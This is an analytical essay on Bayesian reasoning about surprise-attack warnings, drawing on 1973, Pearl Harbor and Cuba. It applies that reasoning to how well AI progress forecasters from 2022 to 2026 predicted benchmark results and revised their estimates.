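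| Evidence so far | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 199 (0.5%) | 1 to 199 (0.5%) |
| Troop build-up | 9 to 199 (4%) | 9 to 199 (4%) |
| Build-up and evacuation | 900 to 199 (82%) | 45 to 199 (18%) |

After the build-up alone, both observers should still expect no attack, and they would be right in about 96 such weeks out of 100, so the objection is sound to that extent. But they have also reassessed, because their estimate has risen from 0.5 percent to about 4 percent, almost nine times what it was. An outsider might not notice, since most people would call both figures "low". AMAN's survey of October 5, 1973 used the same word, and readers can't tell from that word whether the analysts had raised their estimate since September. Ben-Zvi's phrase "without reassessment" is therefore hard to apply to estimates that contain no numbers.

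### How an assumption disarms the evidence

The second observer's reasoning is legitimate if he knew about the quarrel beforehand and asked himself how often such quarrels make advisers leave. But people often start from the belief that no attack is coming, infer that the evacuation must have some other cause, and settle on a quarrel as the most likely one. Even if a quarrel is the best harmless explanation, advisers may still rarely leave in peacetime, and the likelihood ratio depends on how often they do. Someone who reasons this way counts the assumption twice, once in the low prior and again in the low ratio.

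Zeira had even less excuse on October 5, 1973. He admitted that he could not explain the Soviet airlift, so he had no good reason to treat it as weak evidence.

Sometimes the ratio falls without any such mistake. Jack Zlotnick was a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's experiments with Bayes' rule. His *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a big power that threatens a small neighbor for weeks before it invades. By the time its troops move to the border, the threats and propaganda have ruled out the possibility that nothing unusual is happening. The only peaceful explanation left is that the big power is applying extreme pressure, and it would move its troops forward in that case too. The ratio for the troop movement is therefore close to 1, and the odds hardly change. Stalin faced roughly this situation in the spring of 1941, and so did the French and Germans in early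 2022.

Doubts about a source can also lead analysts to discount evidence. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, used the example of Cuban refugees who reported Soviet missiles near Havana in 1962. An analyst sure that Moscow would never send missiles would rate the refugees as unreliable, and then treat their unreliability as a reason to believe there were no missiles. Zlotnick advised analysts to set aside whether such reports were true and ask how much more likely they were to appear if missiles were on the way than if they were not. Stalin made the same circular mistake when he dismissed the source in the German air force staff as a spreader of disinformation.

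A prior of zero never changes, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. If McMorris meant literally that there was no chance of a surprise attack on Oahu, no evidence short of the attack itself should have changed his mind. But evidence can change even a very small prior. With prior odds of 1 to 19,999, the build-up and the evacuation, with the evacuation at its full ratio of 100, would together raise the probability to about 4 percent.

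The evidence behind a prior also weakens with age. Zlotnick pointed out that a government's assurances become less informative over time, because governments reconsider. By October 1973 the Israeli conception deserved much less confidence than when AMAN adopted it, even if AMAN had received no contrary report.

Experiments at the University of Michigan suggest that people revise their priors less than their own judgments of the evidence warrant. Zlotnick reports that students there read a series of events and judged how much more likely each was before a war than in peacetime. When their ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favor of war, they typically put the odds at only 2 to 1. When the ratios implied 19 to 1 in favor of peace, they said about 6 to 1. This supports Ben-Zvi. Some of the events may have been connected, in which case multiplying the ratios would exaggerate the odds, but students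 also revised too little when they drew poker chips from a box, where the draws were independent.

### Counting one event several times

An observer may multiply two likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent, both when an attack is coming and when it isn't. Suppose a satellite, a spy and a newspaper all report the build-up in the example. Counting each report at a ratio of 9 would give odds of 729 to 199, or a 79 percent chance of attack. But all three reports describe the same build-up, so if nobody doubted that it was real, the chance is still 4 percent.

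In a 1967 replay of the Cuban missile crisis, the CIA's analysts combined reports whenever treating them separately would have counted the same evidence twice. For example, they counted successive photographs of one missile site under construction as a single piece of evidence. This left them with few separate pieces of evidence, and Zlotnick admitted that the final odds depended heavily on the starting odds, which were partly guesswork.

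Different signs can also share a cause. An army that practices crossing a canal brings up boats, bridges and engineers together, so once an observer has seen the boats, seeing the bridges adds little evidence of an attack. The evacuation in the example keeps its full weight as evidence only because an exercise would not cause it.

Weak signs can add up if they are independent. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, gives the example of an Israeli minister who called his country's economic situation one of war and scarcity. An analyst might think this statement 99 percent likely if Israel was planning an attack and 80 percent likely if it wasn't, which would raise a 10 percent estimate that Israel was planning one only to 12 percent. Eleven independent items of that strength would take the estimate past 50 percent, but eleven gloomy speeches by ministers of the same government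 would not, because they would probably all have the same cause.

### Acting on a small probability

Whether to take a precaution depends on the probability of attack, p, the cost of the precaution, C, and the loss it would avert if the attack came, L. The average loss from doing nothing is pL, so the precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

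If calling up some reserves costs a twentieth as much as the loss it would prevent, C/L is 5 percent. After the build-up alone, when the chance of attack is 4 percent, both observers can reasonably wait. After the evacuation, both should call up the reserves, even though the second still puts the chance of attack at only 18 percent. If he does nothing, his decision is wrong, though his estimate may be sound. Disbelief and failure to prepare are therefore separate errors, as Ben-Zvi recognized in his revision.

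The CIA's replay of the Cuban crisis shows the same gap between belief and action. The analysts began with odds of 10 to 1 against Soviet missiles in Cuba as of January 1962. Moscow had never sent strategic missiles abroad, and aerial photographs had failed to confirm any of more than 200 earlier reports of missiles on the island. By mid-September the evidence had reduced the odds to 3 to 1 against, and by the end of the first week of October to even. Zlotnick concluded that the calculation supported the official estimate of September 1962, which had judged missiles unlikely. If so, the estimate was reasonable although it was wrong. But odds of 3 to 1 against still mean a 25 percent chance of missiles, which would justify a good many precautions. (The analysts in 1967 knew how the story ended, and this may have influenced their ratios.)

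*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which models the decision to warn, applies similar reasoning to Pearl Harbor. It concludes that the possible attacks were each fairly improbable, but their consequences were so grave that the calculation might have helped the commanders. It also treats the Japanese fleet's radio silence as strong evidence, which Americans misread. That seems debatable, since Kimmel had often faced such silences before, and a silence that common in peacetime has a low likelihood ratio.

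The C/L rule produces many false alarms. If a government acts on an 18 percent chance of attack, no attack will come in more than four cases out of five. If L is 100 and C is 5, five such alerts cost 25 and avert an average loss of about 92, so the policy is good, even though most alerts will look like mistakes. The public and colleagues may then stop believing the warnings. According to a note in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Elazar complained after the spring alert of 1973 that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. C should therefore include both the reservists' wages and the damage a false alarm does to the credibility of the next warning.

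Any estimate of a precaution's drawbacks should also include the risk that it provokes the enemy, which Stalin feared. A precaution that deters an attack, however, is worth more than the simple rule implies. Weighing these effects is as much a political judgement as a military one. An analyst can estimate p, the probability of attack, but the government has to decide what burdens it will accept and what it cannot bear to lose.

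Planners who wait for "unambiguous warning" have in effect set the threshold close to 100 percent. Copple describes a meeting at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to agree on what the phrase meant, and failed. She recommends plans that take effect on ambiguous warning. The C/L rule supports this, provided the first steps cost little. At 4 percent it would be foolish to mobilize a whole army, but reasonable to cancel leave and wake the border troops before dawn.

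### What a collection of disasters cannot show

Suppose a hundred governments each face a build-up like the one in the example, and all keep to the assumption that no attack is coming. About 96 are right, and few people hear of those crises. A historian who studies the other four will find in each case that a settled belief overrode signs of attack. All four will fit Ben-Zvi's thesis, although all hundred governments made the same reasonable judgement.

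Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, warned that hindsight bias affects retrospective case studies and urged caution about their explanations. He cited experiments by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, who found that people who know how an event turned out tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did at the time. This bias inflates likelihood ratios. For example, the evacuation of the Soviet families looks like overwhelming evidence of an impending attack to anyone who knows that Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6.

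Chan also argued that accuracy alone is a poor measure of warning, because a forecast has to serve some policy. The Foreign Office researcher, for example, forecast peace every year. He was right in about 96 percent of those years, but he missed both world wars, and his forecasts did not help his government decide when to prepare.

*Recognition Patterns of Business Analysts*, a study of economic forecasters, argues that a forecaster who catches the real turning points only by ignoring the risk of false warnings deserves less credit for catching them.

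Gat lists thirteen wars that opened with a successful surprise, and says the list includes every such attempt in the twentieth century. He concludes that closed minds and groupthink can't explain the record, because the victims' psychology must have varied and the outcome never did. The list raises a different difficulty for Ben-Zvi, because if every victim held to an assumption, comparing the victims with one another can't show that the assumption caused the surprise. Midway can't provide the missing comparison, because it comes from the middle of a war, where Gat agrees that surprise often fails.

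Gat considers two objections to his list. The first is that some failed attempts may be unknown, and he replies that historians know twentieth-century wars too well for that. The second is that attackers can wait until the defender relaxes, but he still finds it astonishing that every attack that went ahead succeeded. His second reply seems weak. If attackers call off their plans whenever they see that the defender is ready, nearly all the attacks that go ahead will achieve surprise, even against defenders who are alert most of the time. Gat's figure measures how often an attack surprises its victim, but to judge whether the victim was unreasonable, we need to know how often signs like those it saw lead to an attack.

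Barnea replied to Gat in 2025 that good intelligence work can prevent surprise. His examples include the Mossad's warning, a year ahead, that the Shah of Iran would fall, which gave Israel time to stockpile oil. This shows that analysts can foresee a sharp break with the status quo, but it doesn't address Gat's claim, which is about attacks at the start of a war. Barnea also blamed Israel's failure to reform its intelligence services after earlier surprises. Gat answered that no reform in any country had changed the record on surprise attacks.

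He denied, though, that he considered surprise inevitable. He wrote that warning comes in degrees, and that even an incomplete warning led Israel to reinforce the Golan in 1973. Because no country can stay on full alert, he recommended a permanent minimum defense that would prevent a catastrophe if no warning came. In terms of the C/L rule, this means permanently maintaining the precautions that are worth their cost at the prior of 0.5 percent a week.

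Betts was more pessimistic than Barnea about reform. He argued that ambiguous evidence makes certainty impossible, that new institutions decay, and that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Most of the usual remedies create new problems. For example, a government that always prepares for the worst case would exhaust itself with false alarms. Chan also doubted that competing intelligence agencies would prevent surprise, and thought they might make things worse. One reason may be that a leader given several estimates can choose the one he already believes.

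### Build-ups that did not end in attack

To settle how much of Ben-Zvi's thesis is hindsight, researchers would need a set of crises chosen without regard to how they ended. For each build-up they would record the signs available at the time, the probability analysts gave to an attack, whether anyone with authority reviewed the main assumption, and what happened. They could then see how often advisers leave or bridging equipment is moved forward when no attack follows, and estimate likelihood ratios instead of inventing them. The thesis would gain a lot of support if, among crises with similar signs, governments that never reviewed their assumptions were surprised more often than those that did.

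Such a collection is hard to make. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) finds that scholars still concentrate on single cases of failure, partly because successes attract less notice and often stay secret. A crisis that ends without an attack is also ambiguous, as in the spring of 1973. Zlotnick noted that testing a method on current events takes a long time to produce a useful result, because next week usually looks much like this week.

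The CIA recorded one crisis of this kind. In August 1969, after months of clashes on the Sino-Soviet border, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month, but no attack came. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that on August 30 six senior analysts from different offices put the probability of an attack at anything from 20 to 85 percent, with an average of 37.5 percent.

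Every week in September the analysts gave a new estimate and also judged how likely that week's events were if an attack was coming and if it was not. For five of the six analysts, the probability calculated from those judgements was always lower than the one they stated directly. They seem to have been slow to give up their fear of war, much as the Michigan students were with their starting odds. If people cling to alarming beliefs as well as comforting ones, then "the assumption prevails" may describe ordinary caution about changing one's mind, which does harm only when the assumption is wrong.

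Fisk did not claim that one crisis proved the method superior, and he noted that if the Soviets had attacked, the analysts' direct estimates would have looked better. He valued the written record more. It showed that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking that September as irrelevant, while another had taken it as strong evidence against war. The analysts had failed to resolve earlier arguments because none of them could tell which facts the others had considered.

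From 1974 to 1976 the agency used a similar method to follow the risk of another Arab-Israeli war. Schweitzer recalls times when the probability of some kind of fighting rose and then fell back. He did not think this showed the higher figure had been wrong, since fighting might easily have broken out. A large set of such forecasts would allow a proper check, because attacks should follow about a fifth of the 20 percent estimates.

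### Which indicators deserve priority

Ben-Zvi advised governments to give tactical indicators priority over strategic assumptions. Given the objection, this advice is unsound as a general rule about what to believe. In the example, an observer who expected an attack because of the build-up alone would nearly always be wrong.

The advice is much better as a guide to precautions. Indicators can justify putting troops on alert even while the assumption still gives the best prediction, and a government can do this without first settling the argument between its analysts. The advice also holds for the few indicators that would be improbable if the harmless explanation were true. Better candidates are steps that would be harmful or pointless for an enemy that did not mean to attack, such as the Egyptian army's removal of its own mines. A large number of troops is often not improbable under the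 harmless explanation.

Analysts would find it easier to recognize these indicators if they wrote down in advance what each one would mean. If AMAN's research department had recorded in September 1973 how unlikely it thought the Soviets were to evacuate their families during an exercise, it would have had trouble treating the airlift as a minor puzzle on October 5.

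## AI forecasts made before the results were known

People who forecast AI progress usually give numbers, unlike AMAN in 1973, and some of the dates they made forecasts for have passed. Their nearest equivalent to a strategic assumption is a capability ceiling, a limit they believe AI systems will not exceed, either ever or by a given date. Researchers have scored two large sets of AI forecasts, and both include some that were much too low. However, a forecast can be too low even if the forecaster did not make Ben-Zvi's error.

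### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a track record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants worked in teams through four stages, and the organizers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts closed on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

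By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of the answered questions were about how well AI systems would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Content | Superforecasters | AI experts |
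|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from high school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal score in the leading contest for high school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

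Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad result, in July 2025, was the biggest surprise. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted just before the contest that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score.

The experts' lead may owe something to luck, because few AI specialists answered some of the questions. Only nine gave a date for the arrival of "advanced AI", according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

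### How much the four misses show

The four results were not independent, since all four depended on the rapid improvement of large language models. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities as if the results were independent gives about 1 chance in 32,000 that all four would happen, against about 1 in 500 for the experts. This makes the superforecasters' record look worse than it was, like counting three reports of one troop build-up as three build-ups. If the four results were a single surprise, the superforecasters had given it about a 10 percent chance, and a good forecaster should see one such event in ten happen. The right reading is probably somewhere in between, because Olympiad gold also required reasoning methods that companies developed after most of the gains on MMLU.

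Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts. Individuals in both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple rules. The finding therefore doesn't show that extending a trend could have predicted Olympiad gold.

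The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. So the participants did not simply doubt all new technology. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology. That looks more like general caution than a specific doubt about what AI can do.

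They also misjudged how much companies would spend. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that their forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was already wrong by mid-2023. The forecast must have been too low, since a record cost can only rise. Forecasters who underestimate spending will tend to underestimate the results too, even if they see no limit to what the methods can do.

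The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and the probability they gave to human extinction or other long-run catastrophes. The results therefore do not settle whose views about the distant future deserve more trust.

### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, many people were asking whether AI progress was about to stall. From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, AI Digest, which explains AI to general readers, ran a survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It asked what AI systems would achieve by the end of 2025, and 421 people answered at least part of it.

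Most of the forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. According to Epoch AI, the research group that helped to analyze the results, 73 percent reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years of it or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Given these views, few of them should have assumed a low limit on what AI could do.

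| Question | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems from real projects) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
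| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 that of an expert's solution. The organizers raised several of the starting figures during the survey, after OpenAI announced a new model, o3.)

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. However, the RE-Bench result came from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch thinks newer models might have scored higher. If so, the RE-Bench forecast was too low.

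The overall FrontierMath forecast of 40 percent is less impressive than it looks, because it mixes answers given before and after OpenAI announced o3 in December, partway through the survey. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24 percent on the test, where no earlier model had passed 2 percent. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, point out that this score already exceeded the median earlier respondent's forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch puts the median before the announcement roughly 30 points too low and the median after it about 10 points too high. Most of that difference is between people who answered at different times, so it is little evidence of whether any of them changed their minds.

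Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Epoch read respondents' few dozen written explanations and suggested two causes. Some people did not extend the existing trend and said only that the test seemed hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at hacking competitions would attract unwelcome attention. This second group may have judged the models' abilities correctly and been wrong only about what the companies would publish.

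The forecast was also too low because the organizers told respondents that the best score so far was 35 percent, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent. If the median respondent had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, the forecast would have been 72 percent and the error half as large.

The respondents forecast higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than AI systems achieved. So did *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

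Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of about 81 percent of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80 percent. On revenue, only 58 percent did. Respondents had started from an outdated revenue figure, and many assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. Respondents who expected machines to surpass humans within a few years still underestimated companies' revenue from AI by almost half.

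These numbers show little sign of a general bias against fast progress in the survey. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on January 25, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced. Its questions cover the whole year, so it cannot be fully scored until the year ends.

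Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey for 2025, published her forecasts for 2026 in January of that year. She listed five tasks that she thought AI systems had about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20 percent. She graded the forecasts early, in August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI progress.

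AI systems could clearly do two of the easier tasks. Claude had finished a Pokémon game without special help, and several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. Nobody had yet shown an AI system organizing a wedding for 100 guests, one of the harder tasks. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

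She had also forecast the length of software task that the best AI system would complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, up from just under five. By early March, it already seemed too low to her.

This is weaker evidence than a survey because one person graded loosely defined tasks, with help from AI models. But her record over two years is useful. Planned Obsolescence shows that her 2025 forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Someone whose forecasts are too high one year and too low the next has probably misjudged the pace of progress rather than believed in a fixed limit.

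### A wrong prior is a different error

Ben-Zvi's claim concerns what people do with a prior once contrary evidence arrives, and the tournament's scores don't measure that. By October 5, 1973, AMAN had such evidence in photographs of the Egyptian army massed at the canal. The superforecasters' 2.3 percent was probably a bad prior, but they gave it in October 2022, when nobody had the results of the 2025 Olympiad.

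Suppose one superforecaster gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of Olympiad gold in October 2022, then raised it to 60 percent in July 2024, when a Google system reached the silver-medal standard. Another gave the same 2.3 percent and never changed it. Both would get the same tournament score because forecasts closed in 2022, although only the second resembles Zeira. Telling them apart requires forecasts from the same people before and after a result, which later projects such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collect.

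The participants of 2022 did have some evidence of fast progress, however. That summer Minerva, a Google model, had solved about half of the problems in MATH, far more than earlier systems. In an earlier contest, which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, the true scores on benchmarks such as MATH fell at the far upper end of what AI experts and superforecasters had thought likely, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). One could therefore argue that the participants let their existing belief in slow progress outweigh the new evidence.

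The argument has some merit, but the record does not show that a prior belief prevailed without debate. One team's rationale listed Minerva among several models that its author found extremely impressive. Another described a dispute between members who extended the recent trend and members who took "the long view", noting that people had made optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years. That history is a reason for caution, and the team recorded the case for both sides. By the standard used for the wars, this was a reassessment, whether or not one agrees with the answer. Discussion also had some effect, as the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38 percent during the tournament, though closer agreement did not make the dates correct.

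### Ceilings in the written arguments

Many of the participants' written arguments mention a limit on AI, as would be expected if belief in such a limit explains the low forecasts. Of the nine teams that Hadshar quotes on AI, eight raise the possibility that current methods would run into limits. Several teams wrote that more computing power might not be enough and that general intelligence would need a new breakthrough. Another warned that earlier approaches to machine learning had also advanced quickly before reaching their limits.

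The count overstates how firmly people held these views. Hadshar chose the quotations to illustrate arguments, and each rationale summarizes a whole team, so the passages don't show how many members believed in a limit. Most are cautious, saying that progress "may falter" or that some experts see fundamental limitations. The most definite calls current AI research "a dead end for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of task). One team conceded that most of its members might be drastically underestimating what AI would soon do.

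The superforecasters' probabilities also show that most of them did not expect a permanent ceiling on AI. Asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, they gave median probabilities of 1 percent by 2030, about 20 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100. This belief about timing could still be badly wrong, but they can revise it as the dates approach.

More importantly, these arguments all come from questions about AGI, catastrophe and computing budgets, not from the four scored tests. A person can think that language models will never become generally intelligent and still expect them to do very well on multiple-choice questions. The link between the stated ceilings and the 2.3 percent for Olympiad gold is a plausible guess.

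Money was one of the clearest limits. One team cited an estimate that if spending on training runs kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could afford. The estimate was a sound reason to expect the fastest growth to end, but it was little help in predicting how far spending could rise first.

Some respondents to the survey for 2025 also stated ceilings on what AI could do, although Epoch AI does not count how many. Some gave low forecasts for OSWorld because they thought its tasks required a model to understand what was on a screen, which language models did poorly. Epoch thinks they overrated this obstacle, since a model can do much of the test without looking at the screen.

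The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and the median respondent gave this a 30 percent chance. Many saw another ceiling here, arguing that a model would struggle to invent a truly new kind of threat. Epoch believes they were right about that, but a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of "high" by giving useful help to someone with only basic training. Epoch counts the question as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. (OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved.) Like AMAN waiting for Egypt to get long-range bombers, these respondents were right that one condition had not been met but gave too little thought to another way the event could happen.

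## Whether AI forecasters revise when results arrive

Repeated forecasts from the same people show who changes their mind when results arrive, but the 2022 tournament could not provide them. Testing Ben-Zvi's thesis with such forecasts also requires a way to tell a reasonable revision from one that is too small.

### A test that needs only the revisions

A rational forecaster doesn't expect her next revision to move her estimate up or down on average. If she expected next month's news to raise it on average, she should have raised it already. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

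After the troop build-up, the first observer in the invented border crisis put the chance of attack at 4.3 percent. By his own numbers, there was then a 2.6 percent chance that the foreign advisers would leave, which would raise his estimate to 82 percent, and a 97.4 percent chance that they would stay, which would lower it to 2.2 percent. Weighted by those chances, the two possible estimates average 4.3 percent, the same as his current estimate.

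If a forecaster's estimates keep moving predictably in the same direction, she is probably under-reacting. She revises too little when each piece of news arrives and makes up the rest later. This is a milder fault than the one Ben-Zvi described, because she does revise her estimates.

One revision proves almost nothing, since a forecaster may have raised her estimate by exactly the right amount. Even a run of small revisions in one direction is poor evidence. The observer is right to lower his estimate a little whenever the advisers stay, which is nearly always, because a rare and very large increase when they leave balances the small decreases.

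In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) built a statistical test from this property. They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50 percent and zero when the person is sure. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

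Someone about to see two coin tosses puts the probability of two heads at 25 percent, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to zero and her movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, she goes to 50 percent and then to either zero or 100, and her movement is 5/16 either way. Her average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, as it should.

Too much movement in a forecaster's estimates suggests over-reaction, and too little suggests under-reaction. One forecaster's record can be enough to show over-reaction, but no single series of very small movements can show under-reaction. It is therefore hard to show from estimates alone that a particular forecaster or government clung to a belief.

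Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved about 20 percent more than they should have. The Michigan students had revised too little, giving odds of 2 to 1 when the evidence justified 19 to 1. A later experiment may explain the difference. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, both in the experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they probably over-react to minor model releases and under-react to stronger evidence such as an Olympiad gold medal.

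### The same panel, nine months apart

The best source of repeated forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The institute recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 AI policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

In the summer of 2025 the panel forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panel answered the same question again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Of these, 74 percent stayed within one level of their earlier forecasts, 15 percent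 raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11 percent lowered them by more than one.

The 74 percent is not necessarily a sign of stubbornness, because one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture. A forecaster who moves a fifth of her probability up two levels raises her average by only 0.4. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, to 7.89, and the experts' by 0.20, to 8.06. Those revisions are not obviously small for nine months of news about an outcome fifteen years away.

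The averages alone also can't show how large a revision would have been right. Augenblick and Rabin proved that, unless we know how uncertain a person was, no series of her expected values is impossible or even unlikely for someone rational. The panelists give a probability for each level, so the institute could run the proper test on those probabilities once it has asked the question several more times.

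The direction is a little more informative. The superforecasters started lower than the experts and moved further, as one would expect if they had under-reacted before 2025. But this is only one revision, and because the 264 panelists had all read the same news, their moving together is little more evidence than one person moving. Some of the individual changes are also probably noise, because people seldom give quite the same answer to a hard question twice. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the martingale test to AI agents, points out that such noise makes even a rational forecaster appear to over-react. This happens because an answer that is too high by accident is usually followed by a lower one.

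### Forecasts that results overtook

The panel also forecast a number that changes much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It fits a curve to a model's results to estimate the model's 80 percent time horizon, which is the task length at which the model has an 80 percent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the figure measures difficulty, not how long the AI works.

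When the spring survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts probably relied on METR's original estimate that horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, 1.5 hours grows to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is their median. Nothing shows that the panelists did this calculation, but their answer is what the old trend gives without adjustment. By the time of the forecast, though, there were good reasons to think the pace had quickened. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters put the doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months, which would give 5.5 to 6.5 hours.

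Their longer-term forecast is harder to explain. The median expert expected the 80 percent horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Even on the old trend, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts' median forecasts of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030 together imply that the doubling time will lengthen to more than two years, although the two medians need not come from the same people. This is the closest the panel comes to predicting a capability ceiling, and it would require the curve to start flattening almost immediately.

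In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), a critic of such charts, uses other benchmarks to estimate that the best 80 percent horizon was 26.7 hours on September 1. METR had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so this estimate deserves little trust. But it would have to be more than seven times too high for the panel's 3.5 hours to be right.

Events overtook a forecast about programming even sooner. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

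The result is less dramatic than five years of progress in a few weeks. One reader of the report pointed out that the set had 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2 solved five, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six, and when several companies try new models on the same small set, the best score is partly due to luck. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to two problems out of 15, which was too low by three problems.

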